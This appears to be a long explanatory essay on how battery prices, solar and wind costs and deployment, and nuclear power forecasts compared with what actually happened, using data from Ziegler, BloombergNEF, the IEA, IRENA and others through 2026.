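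Dividing up that saving is awkward because the variables multiply one another. For a part whose cost is proportional to each variable, their method comes down to this:

saving due to one variable = L × ln(old value / new value)

L = (old cost − new cost) / ln(old cost / new cost)

Suppose a part's cost is its price times the quantity used, and both halve. Its cost falls from $100 to $25, L is about 54, and the formula credits each change with $37.50. Applied to every part of the cell, it gives these shares:

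| Change between 1995–2000 and 2010–2015 | Share of the fall in cost |
|---|---|
| More charge stored in a cell of the same size | 38% |
| Cheaper cathode materials | 18% |
| Cheaper anodes, electrolyte, separators, foils and casings | 21% |
| Larger factories and lower running costs | 14% |
| Using more of the cathode's capacity | 9.5% |
| Less waste and fewer rejected cells | 2% |
| More foil per cell, which added cost | −2.5% |

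Denser cells lowered the cost per kilowatt-hour because the can, labour and machine time cost about the same however much energy a cell holds. The cathode in an 18650 cell could hold 1.7 ampere-hours in the late 1990s and 3.1 by the early 2010s, and manufacturers learned to use 95% of that capacity instead of 84%. At 3.6 volts, a kilowatt-hour took about 195 of the older cells and 94 of the newer ones. If the can and assembly cost a constant $1 per cell, they would have gone from $195 to $94 per kilowatt-hour.

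Energy density only about doubled over those years, but Ziegler and colleagues attribute nearly half of the rapid fall in cost to this slower improvement.

Cathodes became cheaper partly because they used less cobalt. Cobalt makes up 60% of the cathode material by weight in Sony's first cells and 6% in a recent nickel-rich type. Frith and colleagues calculate that, at January 2022 prices, the raw materials would cost $135 per kilowatt-hour for the old cathode and $54 for the newer one. Factories also grew, with a typical plant making 27 million cells a year (about 0.14 gigawatt-hours) in the first period and 120 million (about 1.3 gigawatt-hours) in the second. The share due to factory size and running costs is the least certain in the table, ranging from 1% to 26%.

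Ziegler and colleagues then sorted the changes by the kind of effort behind them. They attribute 54% of the saving to research and development, including work on pilot lines, about 30% to economies of scale and only 2% to learning by doing, which they define narrowly as improvement through routine production. The rest comes from changes that fit none of these categories, such as movements in metal prices. They had to judge how much of the saving from cheaper cathodes to credit to research, but research had the largest share in nearly every version they tried. A "learning rate" of 20% therefore describes how price moved as output grew, and is little guide to how much workers and managers learned on the line.

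Their data stop in 2015, and the savings since then look different. From about 2020, car makers returned to lithium iron phosphate (LFP), a cathode that contains neither nickel nor cobalt. An LFP cell holds only about 160 watt-hours per kilogram, but it withstands heat well, so engineers can make the cells large and put them straight into the pack without first grouping them into modules. Cells fill 64% of the volume of such a pack, compared with 35% to 40% of a standard one, which recovers much of the lost energy density. In 2025 the average LFP pack cost $81 per kilowatt-hour, compared with $128 for packs with a nickel, manganese and cobalt cathode, according to BloombergNEF.

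After twenty years of cutting cell costs by raising energy density, manufacturers were now cutting them with a less energy-dense material. In 2020, Ziegler and Trancik had suggested that batteries for stationary storage might fall in cost faster because weight and volume matter less there. In 2025, storage packs became the cheapest kind in BloombergNEF's survey, at $70 per kilowatt-hour.

Each of these steps went into a product that already had customers, and none was a breakthrough of the kind IBM or Envia promised. Buyers of laptops and phones paid for the early improvements, and growing sales then paid for new factories. World demand for lithium-ion batteries rose from about 30 gigawatt-hours in 2011 to 492 in 2021.

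### The price rise of 2026

BloombergNEF published its latest survey on 1 December 2026. The 5% rise in the average pack price was only the second yearly increase since the series began in 2010. The firm's two figures for 2025, $108 and $111, probably differ because it converted the later one to 2026 dollars. Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026) gives the breakdown:

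| Packs | 2026 price per kWh | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All | $117 | +5% |
| Stationary storage | $89 | +23% |
| Battery-electric cars | $104 | +2% |
| China | $88 | +2% |
| India | $121 | +3% |
| Europe | $130 | −4% |
| North America | $145 | +16% |

Cell prices rose mainly because of demand for storage. BloombergNEF expected the world to install 45% more storage in 2026 than in 2025, according to *Global energy storage deployments will see 45% year-on-year ‘growth surge’ in 2026* (Colthorpe, 2026). Orders in China exceeded expectations, and LFP cells ran short while material costs were also rising. By September, CATL and EVE Energy were leading a round of price increases, according to *CATL, EVE Energy lead Chinese manufacturers' battery storage cell price hikes* (Xiao, 2026).

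Taxes added to this. Lu Ruyi describes the changes in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (陆, 2026, *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？*). In April the Chinese government cut the tax rebate on exported batteries from 9% to 6%, and it will abolish the rebate in January 2027. In September it introduced a 2% consumption tax on lithium-ion batteries, which will double a year later.

BloombergNEF's analysts have disagreed over the effect of another Chinese policy change, the end of a rule that required wind and solar developers to install storage. In 2025 McKerracher, the firm's head of transport research, called it a headwind for battery makers. A year later Evelina Stoikou, its head of battery research, listed it among the reasons Chinese prices had risen, according to Kothari. Perhaps developers bought the cheapest storage they could find when they had to install it, and those who now choose to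 install it will pay for something better.

Tariffs and the cost of making batteries locally pushed up prices in North America. Packs there cost 44% more than in China in 2025 and 65% more in 2026. Chinese manufacturers had already begun sending more of their exports to Europe, where prices fell. Joule Post calculates that packs for a 100 megawatt-hour storage project would cost $14.5 million at the North American average price and $8.8 million at the Chinese one. A learning curve fitted to world prices could not have predicted that gap, because governments created much of it.

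### How far price can depart from cost

A single year's storage price can be misleading. Storage packs became 45% cheaper in 2025, largely because Chinese factories had made about 557 gigawatt-hours of storage cells, more than twice what the whole world installed. The 45% fall implies a 2024 price of around $127, so even after the 2026 rise, storage packs were 30% cheaper than two years earlier. That is an average fall of about 16% a year, which is also the long-run rate for all packs. The 2025 price seems to have dropped below the long-run trend, and part of the 2026 rise looks like a return to it.

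McKerracher complains that every year some commentators attribute falling prices to manufacturers accepting thinner margins. He writes that margins did slip in the first half of 2025, but not by enough to explain the whole drop. Over longer periods he is clearly right. Ziegler and colleagues estimated that the cost of making a cell fell 74% between the late 1990s and the early 2010s, and the price also fell about 74% from 2000 to the early 2010s. The commentators have a better case for storage cells in 2025, because the price rose 23% as soon as supply tightened, so it had probably been low partly because of the glut.

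Raw materials limit how far prices can fall. Suppose a cell costs $100, of which $50 is raw material whose price doesn't change, and the other $50 follows a 25% learning rate. After three doublings of production, the cell costs $71. If the whole cost had fallen at the 25% rate, it would be $42. The effective learning rate averages about 11% over those three doublings, and it keeps falling as materials make up more of the total.

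This floor is lower for some chemistries than for others, though, and manufacturers have switched chemistries when they came near it. At January 2022 prices, the raw materials for Sony's original cathode would have cost more than the average finished cell sold for in 2021. The switch to LFP also helps explain why pack prices fell in 2025 even though cobalt and lithium became more expensive. McKerracher warned at the time that it was too early to celebrate.

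Lithium is harder to avoid. Tian Qingjun, a senior vice-president at the Chinese energy company Envision, told Yicai that lithium carbonate had fallen from a peak of about 210,000 yuan a tonne to about 80,000, enough to cut the cost of a storage system by more than 15%. An LFP cell needs roughly 0.6 kilograms of lithium carbonate per kilowatt-hour, so a price change that large shifts the cell's cost by about $11 per kilowatt-hour. By comparison, storage pack prices rose by $17 per kilowatt-hour in 2026. Sodium-ion cells need no lithium, but they cost $80 per kilowatt-hour in China in 2026, against an average of $58 for LFP cells.

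Storage can be expensive even when the cells are cheap. Tesla's Megapack 3, a container-sized battery for power grids, costs about $278 per kilowatt-hour before installation because the price includes the inverter, cooling and controls.

BloombergNEF expects the average pack price to fall again in 2027. Stoikou told Kothari that supply, demand and policy can move prices in the near term but typically don't change the direction over five or ten years. The record since 2022 supports her, as prices rose that year after a jump in material costs and then fell for three years running. She also expects future falls to be gentler than past ones.

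The news site EVXL was gloomier a year earlier. *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025) argued that prices were close to the lowest they could go without new technology. That seems premature, because the cheapest storage packs in 2025 sold for $50, less than half the average. The average could fall a long way if other buyers got closer to that price, though how far depends on whether the sellers were covering their costs.

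### What forecasters expected

In 2013 the physicist Fred Schlachter published an essay called "No Moore's Law for Batteries". According to Scientific American's *Moore's Law and battery technology*, he argued that ion size and the speed of chemical reactions determine what a battery can do, so nobody should count on a breakthrough like the one in computing. A reply on the blog Long Tail Pipe, *There is a Moore’s Law for batteries* (2013), argued that batteries do improve steadily but take a long time to double in capacity. Schlachter has been right so far about energy density, but his title would have been a very poor forecast of price.

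Physics Today's *Can battery technology advance rapidly to transform the prosperity of the world* (2014) recounted a similar split the next year. Steven Chu, a former US energy secretary, thought there was a reasonable chance that a couple of the new approaches would double or triple energy density and lower cost, while the columnist Christopher Mims predicted no breakthrough in the foreseeable future. Mims was right, but batteries still got much cheaper, as Chu had thought possible. The chemist Michael Thackeray expected lithium-ion progress to be "incremental rather than exponential", according to Argonne National Laboratory, where he worked. Prices fell both incrementally and exponentially, because small improvements that each cut the cost by a few per cent compound over time.

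Official cost forecasts were too high. In 2015 Björn Nykvist and Måns Nilsson of the Stockholm Environment Institute gathered published estimates for electric-car battery packs and found that costs had fallen about 14% a year since 2007. At that rate, costs in 2016 were roughly what the International Energy Agency had predicted for 2020, according to *Solving humanity's grand challenges*.

Nykvist and Nilsson showed that official forecasts were too pessimistic, but they estimated a learning rate of only 6% to 9%. They put the average pack at about $410 per kilowatt-hour in 2014. Hoekstra and Alkemade find that battery production grew about 60% a year, which would double cumulative production roughly every year and a half. At a 9% learning rate, that growth would have brought the price to about $200 by 2025. The average car pack actually cost $99, about half as much.

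More recently, Hoekstra and Alkemade re-analysed a database of 1,100 expert forecasts of battery prices for electric trucks. A trend line through the forecasts gives $170 per kilowatt-hour in 2030, $125 in 2040 and $100 in 2050. Packs for battery-electric cars fell below $100 in 2024, 26 years before the trend line reaches that price for trucks. Later forecasts tended to be lower, so the experts were following prices down rather than anticipating them.

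The comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, because truck packs cost more than car packs. Kothari reports that packs for electric buses and commercial vehicles averaged $107 in China and $207 elsewhere in 2026. The forecasts for 2030 already look far too high for China, but elsewhere the price would still have to fall 18% in four years to match them.

BloombergNEF's own forecasts have been both too low and too high. In late 2021 it forecast an average price of $135 for 2022, and the actual price was $151. It forecast $133 for 2024, and the price was $115. For 2026 it forecast a 3% fall, which implied a price of $105, or about $108 in 2026 dollars. The actual price was 8% higher.

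A longer-range forecast did better. Energy-Storage.News' *BloombergNEF: Average battery pack prices to drop below US$100/kWh by 2024* (2021) reported the firm's forecast that packs would cost less than $100 per kWh within three years. The 2024 price was $115, or about $100 in 2021 dollars. This was partly luck, since a jump in material prices raised the price of packs and a later glut lowered it. Still, it fits Stoikou's claim that such shocks matter less over longer periods.

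Hoekstra and Alkemade instead extend the trend. They fit a learning rate of 28% to pack prices and combine it with a cautious scenario for production growth, which gives $91 in 2030, $49 in 2040 and $27 in 2050. In their truck model, the price starts at $150 in 2022 and falls 6% a year, reaching $117 in 2026. BloombergNEF recorded the same figure, though the two are in dollars of different years.

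The forecast of $27 for 2050 is much less secure. It is below the price of the cheapest cell in the 2025 survey, which sold for $36 without a pack. Hoekstra and Alkemade accept that reaching it means moving from nickel-based cathodes to LFP, sodium, lithium-sulphur or lithium metal, preferably with a solid electrolyte. LFP is already sold in huge quantities, but if it can't reach $27, the rest of the fall will depend on batteries that are still hard or impossible to buy.

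## Which energy forecasts were too pessimistic, and by how much?

Official forecasters underestimated solar power by more, and for longer, than they underestimated batteries. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly wealthy governments, made the best-known errors in its annual World Energy Outlook. Auke Hoekstra, who fitted the battery learning curve with Alkemade, has for years drawn a graph comparing the yearly solar additions projected in each outlook with the actual additions. Actual additions rise steeply, while each projection is almost flat from its starting point.

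### Solar additions and the outlooks

*A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, a post on energy researcher Jonathan Koomey's website, reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA) raised its starting point each year to match the latest data but barely changed the projected trend. In its 2010 outlook, the agency projected 180 gigawatts (GW) of solar panels worldwide by 2024. The world passed that total in January 2015 and had about 2,200 GW by the end of 2024. According to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018), the agency's 2018 outlook projected that yearly additions would fall to about 90 GW by 2035, but the world added seven times that amount in 2025.

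| Made in | Forecaster | Type | Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | IEA | Scenario | 180 GW of solar in total by 2024 | Passed in January 2015 |
| 2018 | IEA | Scenario | About 90 GW of solar a year by 2035 | 634 GW in 2025 |
| 2020 | IEA | Forecast | 1,092 GW of all renewables in 2022–26 | About 2,220 GW in 2024–26 alone |
| October 2025 | IEA | Forecast | Over 500 GW of solar in 2026 | 547 GW expected |
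| December 2025 | BloombergNEF | Forecast | 649 GW of solar in 2026 | 556 GW expected |

A study of all the agency's outlooks from 1993 to 2022, which pv magazine covered in 2025, found that their projections of total energy demand were largely accurate but their projections of solar were far too low. The highest solar projection in any of those editions was 15.5 terawatts (15,500 GW) in 2050, in a 2022 scenario that cut net emissions to zero. Even if annual additions stay at about 630 GW, the world will have installed more than 18 terawatts by 2050, though some of the older panels will have worn out.

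### Is a scenario a forecast?

The agency replies that its outlooks contain scenarios, not forecasts. Its central scenario, once called New Policies and now Stated Policies, shows how energy use would change if governments did what they had already enacted or announced. Governments then did more. China introduced a national tariff for solar power in 2011 and raised its targets several times, which a scenario based on the policies of 2010 could not include. Some of the gap in Hoekstra's graph is therefore not the modellers' fault.

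But if policy surprises were the whole explanation, some should have led the agency to lower its solar forecasts. Instead, it revised them almost entirely upwards for well over a decade. A modeller who has raised the same number ten years in a row has learned something about solar costs, or about how governments treat solar, that can inform the next forecast. The agency also encouraged people to rely on its outlook by calling it "the world's most authoritative source of energy-market analysis and projections", a description that pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) quoted with some irritation.

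The reply also doesn't apply to the IEA's other yearly report, *Renewables*, which looks about five years ahead. The IEA itself calls this a "medium-term forecast", for example in *Global renewable capacity is set to grow strongly, driven by solar PV* (2025). These forecasts were also too low, and PV Tech's *Is the IEA continuing to downplay global solar growth?* (2019) suggested they should carry a warning notice.

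In 2020 the International Energy Agency (IEA) forecast that the world would add 1,092 GW of renewable capacity between 2022 and 2026. It raised that to 1,496 GW a year later and by another 424 GW in 2022, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision*. Even that forecast was much too low. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* puts additions at 800 GW in 2025, 16% more than in 2024, and the agency expects 733 GW in 2026. Additions for 2024 through 2026 would then total about 2,220 GW, twice what the IEA forecast in 2020 for all five years.

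The pandemic is a reasonable excuse for one of these errors. In May 2020 the agency expected it to delay construction, and within a year the agency had raised its forecast for 2021 by nearly 40%, according to Carbon Brief's *'Exceptional new normal'* (2021). Few people forecast 2021 well. But the pandemic doesn't explain the errors before it or those after 2021, and the agency's defence holds only for the outlooks, and only in part.

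### Solar additions fall in 2026

Solar additions have now stopped rising. In Renewables 2026, published in November, the agency expects the world to install 547 GW this year, 14% less than the 634 GW of 2025, according to Øvrebø (2026), *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*. BloombergNEF, which counts 655 GW for 2025, expects 556 GW this year. In mid-2026 the trade association SolarPower Europe expected a smaller fall, from 664 GW to 612 GW, according to pv Europe's *Global solar installations hit record 664 GW 2025*.

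These bodies do not agree about the past either. In April the IEA put 2025 additions at 605 GW, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), and by November it had raised its estimate by 29 GW. The research firm GlobalData says 2026 will bring the first fall in additions since 2018, according to Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026), while SolarPower Europe says it will be the first in more than two decades. Small rooftop systems are hard to count, and some analysts measure a plant's capacity before the inverter and others after it, so a forecast that misses by 5% may be as accurate as the data allow.

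Most of the fall comes from China. Until June 2025, Chinese solar developers received fixed payments for their electricity. Since then they have had to compete in auctions and sell at market prices, which collapse at midday in provinces with many panels. Developers rushed to connect plants before the change, adding about 93 GW in May 2025 alone, which makes the 2026 fall look larger. *China Renewable Energy Market Forecast Cut by 13 Percent* (Kizhakedath, 2026) reports that Chinese additions in the first nine months of 2026 were almost 55% lower than a year earlier.

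BloombergNEF's solar specialist Jenny Chase and her colleagues noted that most analysts had seriously underestimated solar for nearly twenty years, but called 2026 "the year when the forecasts turn out to have been too optimistic". BloombergNEF's global solar forecast for 2026 was 649 GW in both December 2025 and August 2026. The company cut it to 584 GW in October and 556 GW at the end of November, according to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026).

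The IEA's October 2025 solar forecast was better than its earlier ones. It projected almost 600 GW of additions that year and then a drop to just over 500 GW, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. The agency also correctly attributed the drop to policy changes in China and the United States, as pv magazine USA's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reported. This suggests it was not right merely because it always forecasts flat additions and growth had stopped.

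Extending the growth curve would have produced much worse forecasts. Solar additions grew by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). A forecast made after 2024 that assumed growth would stay at 32% would have predicted about 1,040 GW for 2026, nearly twice what the world is likely to install.

The IEA now expects 632 GW of new solar in 2030, about the same as in 2025, and its forecast for 2026 to 2031 averages 600 GW a year (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). BloombergNEF expects 658 GW in 2030. Both forecasts are again nearly flat. Flat forecasts are better justified now than in the 2010s, because solar supplies over 8% of the world's electricity and its own output lowers the price it earns at midday. Cheap storage is the main reason they could still prove too low, because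 it lets owners sell midday power in the evening.

### Projected costs

Forecasters also expected solar and wind equipment to cost more than it did. In a 2021 review, Mengzhu Xiao and colleagues compared about 20 studies from before 2019 with actual costs, worldwide and by region. Most of the studies overestimated costs, and many were wrong even about what plants cost at the time.

Xiao also worked on a larger review, *Are we too pessimistic?* (Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, *Applied Energy*, 2025), which collected over 150 scenarios from 40 studies published from 2020 onwards. It found that newer studies start from roughly the right present cost, but almost all still underestimate how fast costs will fall. The table gives its figures for capital cost.

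| Technology | Recent actual cost | Projected for 2030 | Projected for 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large solar plants, per kW | $500 | $350–1,050 | $160–630 |
| Rooftop solar, per kW | $883 | $530–1,010 | $330–685 |
| Onshore wind, per kW | About $1,300 | $940–1,660 | $820–1,570 |
| Offshore wind, per kW | About $3,500 | $1,700–3,700 | $1,300–2,900 |
| Battery storage, per kWh | About $100 | $125–180 | $75–115 |

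Forecasts were most clearly too pessimistic about battery storage, which already costs less than the whole range projected for 2030. Large solar plants and onshore wind farms already cost what some studies expected only in 2050. Rooftop solar and offshore wind still cost more than the whole range projected for 2050, so those forecasts may prove accurate or too optimistic.

*The future arrived early*, the review team's article in pv magazine, describes the solar result as the future arriving decades ahead of time. That is true relative to the more cautious studies. The $500 figure is in the upper half of the 2050 range, and the most optimistic studies project that solar plants will cost less than a third of that by then.

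### Is the comparison fair?

The $500 figure is doubtful. Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues took their solar and wind costs from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), whose global averages give more weight to countries that build more. IRENA reported that the average large solar plant of 2023 cost $758 per kilowatt. Five hundred dollars is closer to what builders pay in the cheapest countries. At $758, solar would have been above the whole 2050 range and in the middle of the 2030 range. The review also gives two base years for its dollars, 2021 and 2023, and American prices rose about 12% between them.

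A global average cost is a poor test of national forecasts, and about 20 of the 40 studies are national. China installed 58.5% of the world's new solar capacity in 2025, and its plants are cheap. If a plant costs $600 per kilowatt in China and $1,000 everywhere else, the weighted average is $766. A forecaster who correctly predicted $1,000 for a country outside China would then appear 31% too pessimistic.

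The average can also change when costs in every country stay the same. BloombergNEF expects China's share of new solar capacity to fall to 43.7% in 2026. With the same two prices, the average would rise to $825, and solar would appear to be 8% more expensive than the year before.

According to the review's abstract, the projected cost of a large American solar plant in 2050 is 30% higher than current costs. But a solar farm in the United States costs between $800 and $1,600 per kilowatt in 2026, according to Joule Post, which is still more than the National Renewable Energy Laboratory's 2024 projection of about $700 for 2050. Import taxes are one reason American costs remain above the projection, since an American buyer now pays roughly three times as much for a module as a European one.

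The laboratory's older projections were too pessimistic. In its 2015 edition, it projected that a large solar plant would cost $1,500 per kilowatt in 2050, in 2024 dollars, and many American plants now cost less than that. Over nine years, the laboratory cut its projected 2050 plant costs by 53% for solar, 48% for onshore wind and 44% for offshore wind. Its projected cost of solar electricity in 2050 fell even further, from $91 per megawatt-hour to $21. These comparisons use one laboratory's projections for one country, so the mix of countries can't distort them.

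For rooftop solar, the review compared the projections with US prices from the investment bank Lazard, which are higher than the world average. By this measure, the actual levelised cost of rooftop power was above the highest projection. The same collection of studies therefore looks too optimistic against US prices, although it looks too pessimistic against a lower-cost benchmark.

Levelised costs are another source of confusion because the studies use such different discount rates. Two European studies in the review use 5% and 10%, and two on Iran use 7% and 18%.

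Forecasts made before about 2020 seem to have been much too pessimistic about solar, onshore wind and batteries. Newer forecasts still seem too pessimistic about batteries. They are probably also too pessimistic about solar plants on average, but by less than the review suggests.

### What wind experts expected

In a 2015 expert elicitation, Ryan Wiser of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and colleagues asked 163 wind specialists for low, middle and high estimates of future costs. They published the results in Nature Energy the following year. In the middle case, the experts expected the levelised cost of wind power to fall by 24% to 30% from 2014 to 2030 and by 35% to 41% from 2014 to 2050, depending on the type of wind farm. They thought there was about a 10% chance that it would fall by more than 40% by 2030.

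Wiser's team repeated the survey in 2020 with 140 experts. Costs had fallen much faster than the experts surveyed in 2015 had predicted, and the second group expected them to fall another 37% to 49% by 2050. That would make wind power in 2050 half as expensive as the 2015 group had predicted.

Those figures also imply that the cost of onshore wind fell by nearly half between 2014 and 2019. The first group predicted that the 2050 cost would be 65% of the 2014 cost, and the second group's prediction was half that, or about 33%. If this is 37% below the 2019 cost, then the 2019 cost was about 52% of the 2014 cost. The first group had given a fall that large less than a one-in-ten chance, even over sixteen years.

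Each expert in the survey gave a range, but the ranges were too narrow. The second group's forecasts have also started poorly. IRENA's average cost of onshore wind power has stayed at about 3.3 to 3.4 cents per kilowatt-hour since 2021, and offshore wind has become more expensive in Europe and the United States.

### Offshore wind becomes dearer

The offshore reversal is clearest in Britain, because the government has published both forecasts and auction results. In 2016 it estimated that power from an offshore wind farm opening in 2025 would cost £106 per megawatt-hour. By 2020 it had cut that estimate to £57, and it expected £47 for farms opening in 2030. Auction results then suggested that even these figures were too high. The table gives all the figures in 2018 prices.

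| British figure | Pounds per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Government estimate of 2016, for 2025 | 106 |
| Government estimate of 2020, for 2025 | 57 |
| Government estimate of 2020, for 2030 | 47 |
| Auction of 2022 | 41 |
| Auction of 2023 | No offshore bids |
| Auction of 2024 | 65 |
| Auction result of January 2026 | 72 |

In 2023 the government set its maximum price too low and no offshore wind developer bid. The wind farms that won contracts in January 2026 should open around 2030. Their price is about 50% higher than the government's 2020 estimate for that year, but still well below its 2016 estimate.

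An auction price can differ from a levelised cost. The earlier contracts guaranteed the price for 15 years and the latest for 20, and a developer may bid low in the hope of selling at higher prices afterwards. So the 2022 price was probably below what those farms would have cost. In July 2023 the Swedish company Vattenfall stopped work on one of the winners, Norfolk Boreas, saying that costs had risen by up to 40%. That November the Danish company Ørsted cancelled two large projects off New Jersey.

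American cost estimates also rose. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory estimated the levelised cost of a fixed-bottom offshore wind farm, one that stands on the seabed, at $78 per megawatt-hour for 2021 and $117 for 2023, a rise of about a third after inflation. The experts surveyed in 2020 had expected the cost of these farms to fall by about a third by 2035.

Steel and other materials became more expensive after 2021, turbine makers raised prices to recover from losses, and too few ships could install the largest turbines. Higher interest rates may have mattered as much, since they raise the discount rate. If a wind farm costs $3,500 per kilowatt, produces 4,000 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt a year and lasts 25 years, its power costs 5.0 cents per kilowatt-hour at a discount rate of 3%, ignoring running costs. At 6%, power from the same farm costs 6.8 cents, or 36% more.

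A global average hides nearly all of this. IRENA's average for offshore wind was about $80 per megawatt-hour in both 2022 and 2024, because China builds a large share of the world's offshore wind farms and builds them cheaply. The forecasts look accurate against that average, and Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues concluded that they were, but a British or American official would disagree.

Forecasts of global offshore wind growth have fallen too. In 2025 the IEA cut its five-year growth forecast by 27%, the largest relative cut for any renewable technology, according to its *Renewable electricity*. The American government's suspension of offshore leasing was a large part of the reason, and several developers had also reduced their 2030 targets, according to the IEA's *Renewables' global growth, driven by solar PV, remains strong amid rising headwinds*.

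### Why the models were too pessimistic

The simplest cause of pessimistic forecasts is old data. Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues traced a European solar projection published in 2021 back through another group's earlier study to a German report from 2015. Under Wright's law, a starting cost that is 50% too high makes every later projected cost 50% too high, even if the learning rate is right. The IEA's battery projection had this problem because it applied a reasonable learning rate of 16% to a high estimate of 2015 battery costs.

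Another cause is the cost floor, a price below which a modeller does not allow a technology to fall. Floors have a basis, since materials such as glass and steel limit how cheap solar panels can get, as lithium does for batteries, but the right number is hard to choose. In 2010, when the average solar plant cost about $5,000 per kilowatt, a floor of $1,000 would have seemed bold. The average fell below $1,000 about ten years later, and from then on a model with that floor would have been wrong by a growing amount. Way's group blame such floors, along with limits on how fast a technology may grow, for much of the pessimism in energy models.

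Limits on growth also push up projected costs. According to the review, modellers' assumption of too few doublings in capacity matters more than the learning rate, which stays fairly steady for solar and batteries. The world had about 40 GW of solar at the end of 2010. Growth to the 180 GW that the IEA's 2010 outlook projected for 2024 is 2.2 doublings, which at a 20% learning rate would cut costs by 38%. Growth to the actual 2,200 GW was 5.8 doublings, enough to cut them by 73%. Even with a perfect learning rate, a modeller using the IEA's projection would have forecast a 2024 cost more than twice the one implied by actual installations.

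Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues also object that most cost curves flatten after 2030, but the modellers have a better case than the review allows. When yearly additions stop growing, each doubling takes longer than the last, so a curve based on Wright's law should flatten. If the world adds 630 GW of solar a year until 2050, cumulative installations will double about 2.7 times, and a 20% learning rate will lower costs by only 45% in 25 years. Solar costs fell by about that much in the six years to 2024. Forecasters who flattened their curves in 2015 were much too early, but flattening them now could be right.

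Only a handful of the 40 studies explain how they arrived at their costs, so it is hard to say how often each cause applies. Nearly all of those used a learning curve, and a learning curve with a positive learning rate can only project falling costs. That suited solar panels for most of the past fifteen years, but it meant forecasters could not represent the rise in offshore wind costs after 2021, when steel prices and interest rates went up. The old data that had made their earlier estimates too high then made them too low.

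## Which energy forecasts were too optimistic, and by how much?

The British government was too optimistic about offshore wind, but other forecasters and planners missed by much more. For nuclear fission, carbon capture, hydrogen, ethanol from plant waste and solar thermal power, the world got at most a third of the projected amount, and in the worst case less than a twentieth. Some of those projections were forecasts, while others were scenarios, targets or company announcements, so they shouldn't all be judged equally harshly. Some technologies fell short because they cost more than planned. Others worked, but buyers needed less of them or preferred a rival, and in several cases a government withdrew money that a projection relied on.

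### Nuclear fission

In 1974 the International Atomic Energy Agency (the IAEA, a United Nations body separate from the IEA) forecast that the world would have 3,600 to 5,000 GW of nuclear capacity in 2000. By 1980 it had lowered its estimate to 1,030 to 1,650 GW. Actual capacity in 2000 was about 350 GW.

The 1980 estimates also covered total generating capacity. In the low case, the world would have 5,230 GW in 2000, about 20% of it nuclear. It actually had roughly 3,500 GW, about 10% of it nuclear. If the agency had been right about the nuclear share and wrong only about the total, the world would have had about 690 GW of reactors. So about half of the nuclear shortfall came from electricity use growing more slowly than expected, and the other half from utilities choosing other kinds of power station.

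Forecasts of US nuclear capacity in 1980 almost quadrupled between 1962 and 1970, then fell by 30% by 1974, the IAEA noted in 1975. The oldest forecast, 40 GW in 1962, came closest to the actual figure of about 52 GW. The US Department of Energy once expected capacity to grow by almost 700 GW in the 1990s, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but it fell slightly. Several models from the early 1970s also greatly overestimated US energy use in 2000 because they extended the trend from years of cheap oil, according to the academy. Nuclear power supplied about 20% of US electricity in 2000, while the promoters Smil recalls had expected it to supply all of it.

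Forecasters slowly corrected their optimism about nuclear power. The IAEA (1989) charted its low estimates from 1980 to 1987, each lower than the last, and called projecting nuclear growth "a most difficult task". According to Nuclear Engineering International, the American government had overcorrected by the late 1990s, and its projections of the world's nuclear power in 2000 were too low.

Cost forecasts were also too low. The Congressional Budget Office calculated in 2008 that American utilities spent about three times their original estimates on the 75 reactors they began between 1966 and 1977, even excluding interest and inflation. The utilities cancelled more than 100 other reactors.

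Reactor costs also rose in France, which seemed to have avoided the American problems by having one state-owned utility build a few standard designs quickly under stable rules. *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (Grubler, 2010) found that, after inflation, reactors completed after 1990 cost about 3.5 times as much per megawatt as those of 1974. Grubler called this negative learning, meaning that costs rise as more units are built, and concluded that it may be impossible to know in advance what expanding such a large and complex technology will cost.

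Grubler had to piece the costs together from little-known public records. Escobar Rangel and Leveque later used figures from the French national audit office and found a smaller rise, from €1.07 million per megawatt at Fessenheim, which opened in 1978, to €2.06 million at Chooz in 2000, both in 2010 money. They also found that costs fell when the utility repeated the same design, and that the increases came with the move to larger reactors. These findings weaken Grubler's explanation for the rise more than his warning to forecasters, because even on the lower figures, a planner who expected the French programme as a whole to make reactors cheaper was wrong.

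The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* disputes that reactors are bound to become more expensive. The institute, an American think tank that favours nuclear power, argues that there is little evidence in any other field that people get worse at a task by doing more of it.

Builders of recent Western reactors have still missed their budgets and dates by wide margins:

| Plant | First budget | Latest cost | Planned opening | Actual or expected opening |
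|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | €3 billion | About €11 billion | 2009 | 2023 |
| Flamanville 3, France | €3.3 billion | €13.2 billion | 2012 | 2024 |
| Vogtle 3 and 4, United States | $14 billion | About $35 billion | 2016–17 | 2023–24 |
| Hinkley Point C, Britain | £18 billion | £31–35 billion | 2025 | 2029–31 |

The Vogtle figures include interest during construction and the others mostly don't, so the overruns are not strictly comparable. Some countries have done better. A South Korean consortium opened the first of four reactors at Barakah in the United Arab Emirates in 2020, three years late, and Chinese builders usually finish a reactor in five to seven years.

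Some American projects were cancelled before they could overrun. In 2008 the utility Progress Energy told Florida's regulators that two reactors would cost $14 billion, triple its estimate of little more than a year earlier, according to Grist. Its successor, Duke Energy, dropped the plan in 2013, after shale gas had made gas-fired power much cheaper. The main error was the cost estimate, and cheap gas ruled out building the reactors at the higher price.

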